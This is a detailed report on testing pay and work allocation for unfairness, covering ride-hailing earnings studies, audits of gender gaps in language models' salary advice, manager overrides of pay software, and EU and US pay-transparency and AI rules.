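In 2019, passengers paid about $60 per hour of driving in the center and about $55 on the Northwest Side, then the cheapest area. By 2023, they paid about $95 to $98 in the center and $70 to $73 on the Far Southwest Side. The gap between the best and worst areas outside the airport grew from roughly 10% to between 30% and 40%, though its exact size is uncertain because a caption in the same paper gives about $30 for the far south of the city. Dang and colleagues also note that hourly prices stayed roughly level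 from late 2021, while local consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2021 and 2023.

The researchers simulated drivers' working days from individual trips. Their program picked a trip at random, added another that started within 15 minutes and one mile of the end of the previous one, and repeated this up to a limit of 8 hours or 25 trips. They then grouped the simulated drivers by when and where they worked. The results for two of these groups, for one week in August 2023, are below.

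| | South Side group | Airport group |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' payments per trip | $12.74 | $21.28 |
| Payments per hour, with 15 minutes' wait per trip | $26.76 | $46.40 |
| Payments per hour, if the airport wait is 45 minutes | $26.76 | about $22 |

Dang and colleagues' text describes the $12.74 as an hourly wage, but their results list it as the amount per trip.

The last row is my own calculation, and it reverses the ranking. The simulation uses a 15-minute wait for every trip because the data contain no waiting times, but drivers often wait much longer at airports. If Uber also takes a larger share of expensive trips in Chicago, as the Oxford results suggest it might, the gap in what drivers receive is narrower than the gap in what passengers pay. If Uber took 20% on the South Side and 40% at the airport, drivers would receive about $21 and $28 an hour, respectively.

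The study is therefore good evidence that trips in some neighborhoods bring in less per hour of driving, but weak evidence about what any real driver earns. Whether the difference is unfair depends partly on whether drivers can choose where they work. A driver who lives on the South Side and has to be home when school closes has fewer neighborhoods to choose from than the app's map shows.

### A gender gap under a gender-blind formula

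A pay gap can also arise when the software applies the same rules to everyone. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber then paid by time and distance, with higher rates when demand was high. Neither the pay formula nor the matching of drivers to passengers used the driver's sex, but men still earned about 7% more per hour than women.

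The researchers attributed the whole gap to three causes. Men had more experience on the platform, and experienced drivers earn more because they learn where and when to drive. Men and women also drove in different places. And men drove faster, which accounted for about half the gap.

Slower drivers earn less per hour on a trip because the formula pays for distance as well as time. Suppose a platform pays $1 a mile plus $9 an hour for time on a trip. A driver who averages 30 miles an hour earns $39 for each hour on a trip, while one who averages 27 earns $36, or about 8% less. The slower driver is paid for more minutes per trip, but that doesn't make up for covering fewer miles each hour.

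A gap that an analyst can explain in full may still be unfair. Experience is the easiest of the three causes to defend, because experienced drivers serve more passengers. Even so, the company could narrow the gap by telling new drivers what experienced ones have learned. Location is harder to defend, because where people drive depends on where they live and where they feel safe. The company chooses to reward speed, and a city might well prefer that it didn't.

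The Oxford study can't show whether dynamic pricing changed the gender gap. Only about ten of its 258 drivers were women.

### Personalized pay

Under the old formulas, two drivers who made the same trip at the same moment received the same pay. Critics say this is no longer true. Dubal (2023) named the practice in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, defining it as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behavior, supply and demand. The definition also includes how software allocates work, because who gets which trip affects hourly earnings as much as the price does.

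Dubal's evidence comes from more than eight years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many compared their work to gambling and resented earning different amounts from colleagues for the same job. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes how, in some weeks, Uber offered a bonus deal to the friends of one driver, Domingo, but not to him. WFDD (2023) reported that in April 2023 two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room, and the company offered one of them slightly more for nearly identical jobs.

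Fieldwork like this is good evidence of how drivers experience the system, but it can't show what the formula contains. Dubal took part in the drivers' campaign, and drivers who organize are probably unhappier than average. The brothers' offers might have differed because Uber was testing prices at random.

Uber denied the charge in September 2026, saying that it does not adjust a trip's price to an individual driver's behavior or use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalize offers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, a republished Guardian report. It also said that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips, and that drivers see the pay and the destination before they accept. Drivers' advocates cite a call with investors about the last quarter of 2023, in which Uber's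 chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences or behavior.

The denial and the remark can both be true, because the denial is about the price of a given trip and the remark is about who is offered it. Suppose every driver gets £18 for a trip to the airport and £12 for a trip across town. If the software sends one driver two airport trips an hour and another driver two trips across town, they earn £36 and £24 an hour, even though no prices are personalized. Testers therefore need to check prices and allocation separately.

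The price test compares offers made to different drivers for the same trip, at the same time and in the same place. If the same driver consistently gets the better price, that suggests personalization, because random price experiments would favor each driver about equally over many offers. If one of two drivers got the better price in 30 of 50 pairs of offers, chance would be a reasonable explanation, because 30 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected 25. If it happened 45 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The next step would be to test whether a driver's past acceptance rate helps predict the offers after controlling for all the details of the trip.

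In the allocation test, the tester lists the drivers who were free and close enough to take each trip. If five drivers were equally close, each one's expected share is a fifth of the trip's value. Adding up these shares over a month gives each driver an expected total, which the tester can compare with the value of the trips that driver was offered. Using accepted trips instead would mix the software's choices with the drivers' own.

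Personalized pay can be unfair even when it doesn't disadvantage people by sex or race. A platform that paid each driver the least they would accept would pay the lowest rates to people with rent due and no other job, the opposite of what the need rule requires. It would also break the equity rule by paying drivers differently for the same work. Someone who thinks any freely accepted price is fair could defend this, but drivers who can't see what others get, or what the passenger pays, have little to bargain with.

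Dubal also disputes Cook and colleagues' view that drivers' preferences and constraints explain the 7% gender gap. She argues that Uber's way of setting wages produced it. She is right that Uber chose a pay system that rewards speed. But Cook and colleagues' results don't show Uber offering women less than men for the same trip, so the gap is not evidence of personalized prices.

### Shift scheduling

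Employees of conventional firms, like platform workers, can commit hours they aren't paid for. Suppose scheduling software gives two shop workers 30 hours each at $18 an hour, then cancels one worker's six-hour shift on the morning it was due to start. That worker earns $432 instead of $540. Payroll records show $18 an hour for both, but the worker whose shift was cancelled kept 30 hours free and so earned $14.40 for each hour committed. Unpaid on-call time has the same effect.

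Hours can be shared unfairly even when nobody loses a shift. Suppose two employees each want 25 hours a week. One is free at any time, and the other has to collect a child from school. Software that favors people with open availability might give the first 25 hours and the second 15. A simple measure is hours received divided by hours wanted, which here is 100% for the first employee and 60% for the second. The tester can compare the average percentage for men and women, or for parents and everyone else.

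To test whether good shifts are shared fairly, the tester can count who was free and qualified for each one. Suppose a store fills 100 busy Saturday shifts over several months, with one person on each, and eight people, three of them women, are eligible every time. An even split would give the women 37.5 shifts. If they got 25, they fell short by 12.5 shifts, or 2.6 standard deviations. If a busy shift brings in $60 more in commission than a quiet one, as in the earlier case of Brandon and Dennis, the women together lost $750. The result is less certain than a gap of 2.6 standard deviations would normally be, though, because the manager's favoritism toward one man could account for most of it.

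This calculation takes people's declared availability as given. If women declare fewer free Saturdays because of child care, they have fewer chances at the busy shifts, and the expected number doesn't reflect that loss. Availability can even be a tainted variable, as when staff stop offering Saturdays because the software never gave them any. It is worth repeating the count with everyone who is qualified, whatever their declared availability, and asking what explains any difference.

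In *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?*, Storer, Schneider and Harknett (2020) used survey data on American retail and food-service workers matched to their employers. They found that non-white workers had more unstable schedules than white workers, and that the gap was larger among women. Part of the gap arose because white and non-white workers worked for different companies, but having a manager of a different race also contributed significantly. The study did not test scheduling software.

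### Tasks that do not lead to promotion

Office workers on the same salary can spend their time on very different work. Some tasks, such as taking minutes, organizing farewell parties and sitting on unpopular committees, help the organization but do little for the career of the person who does them.

Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied who ends up doing work that does little to help a person get promoted. They put people in groups of three and gave each group two minutes in which any member could click a button. If nobody clicked, everyone got $1. If one person clicked, that person got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Everyone therefore gained if somebody clicked, but gained more if it was somebody else. Over ten rounds, with new groups each time, women in mixed-gender groups volunteered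 about 48% more often than men.

When the researchers ran sessions with only men or only women, groups of men found a volunteer as often as groups of women did. This suggests that women volunteered more in mixed groups because everyone expected them to, not because they enjoyed helping more.

In another version, a fourth person could ask one member of the group to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men, whether a man or a woman was asking, and said yes 76% of the time, compared with 51% for men. Multiplying the two differences gives women about twice as many of these tasks as men (1.44 × 76 ÷ 51 ≈ 2.1). The sums of money were tiny and the task was artificial, but the researchers found a similar pattern when a large university asked its faculty to volunteer for a committee, and 7% of the women and 2.6% of the men did so.

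Software that assigns work could make this worse even if sex isn't one of its inputs. A tool designed to find somebody quickly would learn who tends to say yes and ask that person again, and each acceptance would make further requests more likely. Taking turns, or drawing lots among people with the right skills, avoids this.

To test for the problem, an employer has to decide which tasks help a career. It can ask the managers who make promotion decisions, or look at what recently promoted people had spent their time on. It can then compare how many hours employees spend on these tasks. If one engineer spends 30 of 40 hours a week on them and another spends 22, the difference over a 46-week year is 368 hours. By the time promotions are decided, that will look like a genuine difference in experience, and a test that adjusts for experience will count it as a legitimate reason to promote the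 first engineer.

### The data a worker or auditor needs

Most of these tests are simple once the tester has the records, but getting hold of them can take years. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, repeatedly asked the company for all the data it held about him. It refused some of the requests and only partly met others, Ben Ali told Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*. An Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that trade secrets don't justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Even the Oxford researchers, with 258 sets of files, had no passenger fares for the year before dynamic pricing. A complete request would cover:

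- the times at which each worker logged in, received an offer, accepted it, started the job, finished it and logged out
- every offer, including those the worker declined or missed, with the price and the expected time and distance
- what the customer paid, what the worker received, and any tips or discounts, with one number that links them to the same job
- the bonuses available to each worker, including workers who didn't get one
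- the worker's costs, such as fuel, insurance, vehicle hire and tolls
- the location and time of each job, and which other workers were free nearby
- for shifts, the hours each person wanted and could work, and every shift the employer assigned, changed or canceled, with the notice it gave
- for tasks, whom the manager or software asked, who agreed, and how long the work took
- a code for each worker that stays the same over time without revealing a name, with the dates on which the worker joined and left
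- sex, race and age, where workers are willing to give them
- any scores or predictions about the worker that the software used
- the date and place of every change to the pay or allocation system, including price experiments

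## Testing the AI's recommendations and what managers do with them

An employer can test pay software before it affects anyone's pay. In a matched-pair audit, the tester gives the system two cases that are identical except for one attribute, such as gender, and compares the recommendations. If the software recommends $84,000 for Mark and $82,000 for Anna, and their files are otherwise identical, experience can't explain the $2,000 difference. Real payrolls rarely contain two people who match this closely, so a pay regression must adjust for many factors.

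### Running a matched-pair audit

1. Build realistic cases from the kind of records the system will see, such as anonymized staff files, and use the employer's own prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* started from 2,484 public résumés in 24 occupational categories.
2. Change one attribute and nothing else. Use many names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or social class. Have a program check that no other word differs.
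3. Send each prompt several times. Language models usually add some randomness to their answers, so the same prompt can produce two different salaries. The tester needs to know how large this noise is.
4. Fix the model version and its settings, especially the temperature, which controls the randomness, and repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) looked at which job postings models recommended women for instead of men. With Llama-3, those postings paid about 15% more than the ones for which it recommended men. With Llama-3.1 they paid about 3% less, a gap that disappeared after adjustment for factors such as the type of job.
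5. Choose the main comparison in advance and correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 100 tests at the usual 5% would each have a threshold of 0.05%.
6. Report each model separately, in dollars and as a percentage. If one model favors men by $3,000 and another favors women by $3,000, the average gap is zero, but an employer may use only one of them.

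The analysis uses the difference within each pair. Suppose the average gap across 200 pairs is $600 in men's favor, and the gaps have a standard deviation of $3,000. The standard error is $3,000 ÷ √200, or about $212, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $180 to $1,020. If the tester instead compared 200 men with 200 different women, and salaries in each group had a standard deviation of $30,000, the standard error would be $3,000 and the test would almost certainly miss a $600 gap.

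Testing the AI's recommendations requires different cases, even if each prompt is repeated many times. Thirty answers about one nurse in Denver show how the model treats that nurse, but the model may treat an engineer differently.

### An audit of salary advice to job candidates

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Nadja Born, Jared Curhan and Hannah Riley Bowles, October 2026) reports two experiments, with 86,000 queries in all, on the advice that language models give to people negotiating a job offer.

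The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended prompts, modeled on how professionals in executive courses had used an AI negotiation coach. Each imaginary user was a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant, aged 35 or 45, who stated their gender. On average, the AI recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men than for otherwise identical women, and the average was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

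For the second experiment, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. Only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for most of it. Without that model, the average would be about $2,450. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap and on the separate figures than on the average.

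The models also suggested a wider salary negotiating range for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

The advice to women and men also differed on terms other than salary. The researchers had each model rank 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work, and for parental leave, were about 2.3 times as high for women as for men. The odds were higher for men on stock options (about 1.6 times) and salary increases (about 1.3 times). In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although no prompt had mentioned children or family duties, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

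The models tended to follow a familiar stereotype, giving men the terms that 500 American adults associated more with a breadwinner and women the terms they associated more with a caregiver (the rank correlation was 0.71 in absolute value). An employer that tests only salaries could miss the consequences, because a man who negotiates $10,000 a year in stock and a woman who negotiates two days a week working from home may still have equal salaries.

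Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are replying to a possible defense of the models, which is that the models predict women's and men's average preferences, and more women do want flexible hours. This defense is also weak for the salary targets, because few people would prefer less money for the same job.

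### Audits with different results

*Before a Human Reads the Name* had five models estimate salaries from the employer's side, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are older than most of those in Born and colleagues' audit. In all ten combinations of model and role, male versions of the résumés got higher average estimates than female versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

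Those résumés differed in wording as well as in name, honorific and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, the researchers took 300 résumés and also paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording.

When the models played an ordinary recruiter and the wording was held constant, a male name, honorific and pronouns raised estimates by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models tested. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, showed no clear effect. When the models played a senior expert, only Llama still gave men significantly higher estimates. But the male wording raised estimates in every model and both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Deleting names from performance reviews may therefore not be enough if managers describe men and women in different words.

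*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) had four models suggest an opening salary request for jobs in Denver. The prompts described the user in a few words, such as "female", "Hispanic" or "refugee". The models sometimes suggested substantially lower salaries for women, and 111 of the 400 comparisons between groups were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the models were responding to some of the descriptions.

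That total is weak evidence about gender, because only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women. The researchers corrected for multiple tests in an experiment on exam questions but report no such correction for salaries. They also combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This shows how far apart the extremes can be, but not what a typical user would experience.

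Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, respond to a user's identity without being asked to. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, added the same salary questions to each, and compared the answers by the person's gender and ethnicity. Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries for women than for men, and both models recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users than for White users. The largest average difference was just over $400.

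The paper's abstract presents higher salaries for women as a general finding, but only one of the two models showed it. The results on ethnicity are also hard to interpret because the conversations were not matched pairs. Different people wrote different conversations, and most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the models may have been responding to region or topic rather than race.

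The clearest finding of no gender gap comes from *When AI Sets Wages* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, 2025), which had eight models recommend an hourly rate for each of 60,000 profiles from a freelance platform. The researchers removed any existing names, then gave profiles a common male name, a common female name or no name. The recommended rates showed no significant gender gap for any model or occupation.

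Telling the model to adjust the rate for gender made little difference. GPT-4o produced a gender gap only when the prompt stated that one sex charged much more and insisted that the model price accordingly. It then gave rates that were 19.8% higher for men or 22.2% higher for women, depending on the prompt. Auditors should therefore read the prompt as well as test the model.

Location had a much larger effect. When the researchers changed the location on American profiles to the Philippines, GPT-4o's average rate fell from $71.12 to $32.81. Changing the location on Philippine profiles to the United States raised the rate by 107%. A firm instruction to ignore location reduced that gap to 25%. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on the employer's standard, because an employer that accepts market pay will expect some difference between countries.

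GPT-4o also recommended 46% higher pay for a freelancer of 60 than for one of 22, and an instruction to ignore age barely changed the gap. But the researchers had removed all signs of work experience from the profiles, so age was the best remaining clue to it, and a model that rewards experience would recommend more for the older person. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because another pair of averages in the same paper implies about 34%.

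### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | What the model provided | Signal of gender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* | Salary target for a candidate | Stated, or name and pronouns | Men higher in all four models |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Opening salary request | Stated | Women lower in some cases |
| *Before a Human Reads the Name* | Salary estimate by a recruiter | Name, honorific, pronouns and wording | Men higher in all five models |
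| Kearney and colleagues | Starting salary for the user | Earlier conversation | Women higher in one of two models |
| Cohen and colleagues | Hourly rate for a freelancer | Name | No gap in any of eight models |

The choice of model matters. When Born and colleagues gave four models the same task, the largest gap was ten times the smallest. The models' age does not seem to explain this, because some early models showed little bias. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's salary estimates were almost equal for men and women, and *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found average gaps of about 1% or less.

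The studies disagree partly because their prompts signal gender in different ways. GPT-4o-mini responded to masculine and feminine wording but not clearly to names, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues finding no gap in GPT-4o when they changed only the name. But Born and colleagues' second experiment found a gap using only names and pronouns, so the disagreement must also have another cause.

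One possible explanation is the amount of information about each person. The freelancer profiles described each person's services and skills, while Born and colleagues deliberately said little about the candidates in their first experiment. A model with few facts about a person may rely more on associations with their gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, an instruction to judge by the name alone widened the gap in eight of ten cases, which fits this explanation. The instruction may also have widened the gap by drawing attention to the name.

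The task could matter too. When a model advises a woman on what to ask for, it has more room to make assumptions about what she wants or how an employer will react to her than when it prices a freelancer's services. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) likewise found that a model gave gender minimal weight when it scored freelancers' suitability for projects. The format of a task can also change the result. A report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes a study in which models favored women's résumés when choosing between a man and a woman, but came closer to parity when they rated résumés one at a time.

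The difference between hourly and annual pay is a less likely explanation. The American Society of Employers' *Implications of AI in Compensation* describes another test that used annual salaries and again found no gender gap, although the models now favored workers in their late thirties over older ones.

None of these audits varied the task, the signal and the amount of information separately on the same models, so it is still unclear which matters most. Running the freelancer and negotiation prompts through the same models, with the same names, would be a good start. An employer needs to test only its own model, prompts and records, which is simpler.

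### What a matched-pair audit cannot show

An audit of a model's recommendations doesn't measure their effect on pay. Suppose 30% of candidates follow the model's advice, and each extra dollar they request raises their final salary by 40 cents. The gaps Born and colleagues found would then add between about $190 and $1,910 to the average pay gap among all candidates. Nobody has measured either figure for this advice, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

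Matched pairs also can't detect bias in data that both cases share. If a manager rated a woman too low, as in the earlier example of counterfactual fairness, her male copy has the same low rating and gets the same raise. The company therefore has to test the ratings separately.

The same problem can arise with job titles. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) compared salary estimates from 11 models with wages in US government records. The models overestimated pay for AI-related jobs by 11.0% and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although AI-related jobs paid only 2.7% more in the matched records.

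Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in a company have AI-related titles, and everyone's work is of equal value. If software recommends a salary of $80,000, plus 10% for an AI-related title, its recommendations would average $83,200 for men and $81,600 for women. An audit that changed only the employees' names would not detect this gap. The tester would have to compare recommendations across the real workforce, or change the titles as well.

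### How overrides create or remove a gap

Where a manager makes the final decision, the tester also has to follow each recommendation to its outcome. The override rate is

recommendations that managers change or reject ÷ recommendations that managers receive.

The company has to define what counts as an override. In Alfitian and colleagues' salary experiment, only about 9% of employees whose managers saw an exact figure received exactly that raise. If any difference counts as an override, the rate was about 91%, but it would be lower if small adjustments didn't count.

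The override rate doesn't show who gained or lost. In both rows below, the company has 100 men and 100 women, and managers override 20 of the 200 recommended raises, or 10%.

| Recommended raises | Managers' changes | Final average raises |
|---|---|---|
| Men 4.0%, women 4.0% | 10 men gain 2 points, 10 women lose 2 points | Men 4.2%, women 3.8% |
| Men 4.0%, women 3.6% | 20 women gain 2 points | Men 4.0%, women 4.0% |

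In the first row, managers create a gap of 0.4 percentage points although they override men and women equally often. In the second, they remove a gap of the same size by overriding only women's recommendations. The general formula is

final gap = gap in recommendations + (men's average change − women's average change),

where an accepted recommendation counts as a change of zero. For the first row this gives 0 + (0.2 − (−0.2)) = 0.4, and for the second, 0.4 + (0 − 0.4) = 0.

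The tester can regress managers' changes to the AI's recommendations on sex and the accepted factors, just as for pay. The tester can also look at individual managers, because a few may account for the whole gap. Some changes will have good reasons, such as a job offer from a rival, so managers should record the reason when they make the change. If they cite rival offers mostly for men, the company should check whether women had similar offers that nobody recorded.

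Even rare overrides can make promotion rates unequal. Suppose software assesses 100 men and 100 women and recommends promoting 20 of each. Managers reject two of the men and six of the women, and accept every other recommendation, including those against promotion. They override 8 of 200 recommendations, or 4%. But 18 men and 14 women get promoted, so the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule.

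### The 5% figure for IBM

News reports often cite IBM as a company whose managers seldom disagree with its pay software. Warsaw Business Journal's *Firms increasingly use AI to monitor and evaluate staff* (2026) reports that IBM managers reject recommended raises in fewer than 5% of cases. The figure probably comes from an earlier article by SHRM, an association of HR professionals, which quotes a speaker named Daly as saying of IBM's system that "less than 5 percent of managers have disagreed with these recommendations".

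That figure is the share of managers who disagreed, not the share of raises they rejected. Suppose 100 managers each receive 20 recommendations, and four managers disagree. If each of the four rejects one raise, the override rate is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. If each rejects all 20, it is 4%. An override rate of 4% could also come from 80 managers rejecting one raise each. It is also unclear from the quotation what counted as disagreement, how much the raises changed, and whether men or women gained.

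A low override rate can mean that the recommendations are good or that managers approve them without much thought. Using IBM's system as an example, Fortune (2019) asked how engaged managers would be if they felt their job was to rubber-stamp an algorithm's decisions.

IBM has also given managers a reason to follow the software's advice. According to Kyzer, IBM executive Gherson said that managers who didn't follow it had twice the attrition on their teams. This doesn't prove that following the advice keeps people from leaving, because a tight budget might lead a manager both to reject the recommended raises and to lose staff.

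A company can measure how much the software influences its managers by having a random sample of them enter their own figure before they see the recommendation. A manager who would have given a 3% raise but accepts the recommended 4% has not overridden the software, so the override rate misses this influence. The company can also include clearly wrong recommendations in a training exercise that affects nobody's pay. If managers accept 95% of the sound recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, their review is catching few of the software's mistakes.

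## Which tests the law requires

Few laws require employers to compare what people received. Most rules written for AI require notice, an explanation or human review, and a company can satisfy all three while paying women less than men for the same work. Older discrimination laws seldom require a test, but they make employers liable for certain unfair results, so employers covered by them have good reason to test before a worker sues.

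### The EU's 5% rule for pay

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive comes closest to a compulsory test of distributive fairness. In the text published by the Council of the EU, employers must report seven figures:

- the average gap between men's and women's pay
- the median gap
- the average gap in bonuses and other variable pay
- the median gap in variable pay
- the share of each sex that receives variable pay
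- the share of each sex in each quarter of the pay scale
- the gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value

Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first report, on 2026 pay, by June 7, 2027. Those with 100 to 149 workers have until 2031, and smaller employers do not have to report unless their country requires it.

The gap within each category has the most serious consequences. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5% in any category, the employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria, and it has not corrected the difference within six months of reporting it. An employer that reports an unjustified 7% gap on June 7, 2027, therefore has until December 7 to remove it. The assessment must cover the reasons for the gap,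 the measures to close it, and whether people returning from parental leave got the raises their colleagues received while they were away.

The 5% threshold applies to the raw gap in the category, and accepted factors such as experience matter only when the employer tries to justify the gap. The gap does not have to be statistically significant. In a category with ten men on €4,000 a month and two women, one on €4,000 and one on €3,500, the women average €3,750. That one lower salary creates a gap of 6.25%, which exceeds the threshold.

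The rule can also miss a large gap. In the earlier example of analysts and managers, women earned 2% less than men in each grade but 16.7% less overall, because few of the women were managers. If each grade is a category, that company would have to report the 16.7% gap but would not have to do a joint assessment.

A gap below 5% can still be unlawful. Employers must correct any gender pay difference they cannot justify, and workers can sue over unjustified differences. Once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. An employer that ignored its transparency duties bears that burden from the start, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. Compensation includes back pay and lost opportunities, and member states may not cap it.

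Employers must also show workers the criteria that determine their pay. I think this will be awkward for a company whose software vendor won't disclose its formula.

The directive covers discrimination based on sex, but not on race or age alone. It recognizes discrimination that combines sex with another ground, such as ethnicity, but does not require employers to collect the data that would reveal it.

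### Which countries have adopted the pay rules

A directive generally binds private employers only after their country has transposed it (written it into national law). The deadline was June 7, 2026, and most countries missed it. The table shows the position on November 20, 2026, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026).

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| In force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
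| Adopted but not yet in force | Finland |
| Partly in force | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| Bill before parliament | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Romania |
| Draft not yet before parliament | Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal |
| No bill | Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Sweden |

Where the new rules are only partly in force, they can cover very little. In Austria and Belgium they apply only to parts of the public sector, and in Estonia and Poland they mainly govern what employers must tell job candidates. Sweden's government has a complete draft but says it does not intend to submit it to parliament.

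The six countries with full laws also differ. Malta gives employers eight days to answer a worker's request for pay information, while the directive allows two months. Spain requires reports from employers with 50 or more workers. In Lithuania, employers send payroll data to the social insurance authority, which calculates the pay gaps, so employers have less room to choose a method that makes the gaps look smaller. Italy does not fine employers for breaking the transparency duties themselves, although an employer that breaks them risks the reversed burden of proof.

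The European Commission said in July 2026 that it remained committed to enforcing the directive (Davies, 2026, *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*). In the meantime, a woman in Germany can sue a private employer for equal pay, because the EU's founding treaty guarantees it and courts have applied that guarantee directly since 1976. But her employer does not yet have to calculate the pay gap between women and men in her category of workers.

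### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. It classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to make decisions about promotion or the terms of work, to allocate tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits, or to evaluate their performance, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, this category includes software that generates scores, rankings or shortlists for access to a role, even if a human makes the final decision, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

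The European Commission has published examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A retailer's scheduling system is high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. A ride-hailing system that adjusts each driver's pay according to passenger ratings and completion times is also high-risk. An app that tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk, provided they can ignore it without penalty.

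Whether a scheduling system falls into the task-allocation category depends largely on how the software uses information about people, not on how evenly it shares out the work. A system that used only declared availability might escape the category because it would not judge anyone's behavior or traits. In the earlier example, such a system could still give one employee all the hours she wanted and a parent only 60%.

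The Act's duties are mostly about process. It sets no maximum pay gap or minimum impact ratio. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must look for bias and correct it. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

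In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk employment systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward. A private employer could install promotion software in November 2027, keep its design unchanged, and never have to meet these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

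### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Platform Work Directive gives these workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, and that member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law.

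The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. But the directive doesn't specify a measure or a threshold. A platform could compare two groups' pay per engaged hour, find no difference, and overlook that one group waits longer for work.

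Only four countries met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli identified three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline passed. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, because *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists it as a topic alongside the other three. Stawiska adds that unions fear other countries will use the change to weaken their existing labor laws.

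### Title VII and the Equal Pay Act

No US federal law requires private employers in general to audit their pay or promotion software. The main law on unfair results is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers pay, promotion and other terms of employment. It doesn't protect independent contractors, so most platform workers can't use it.

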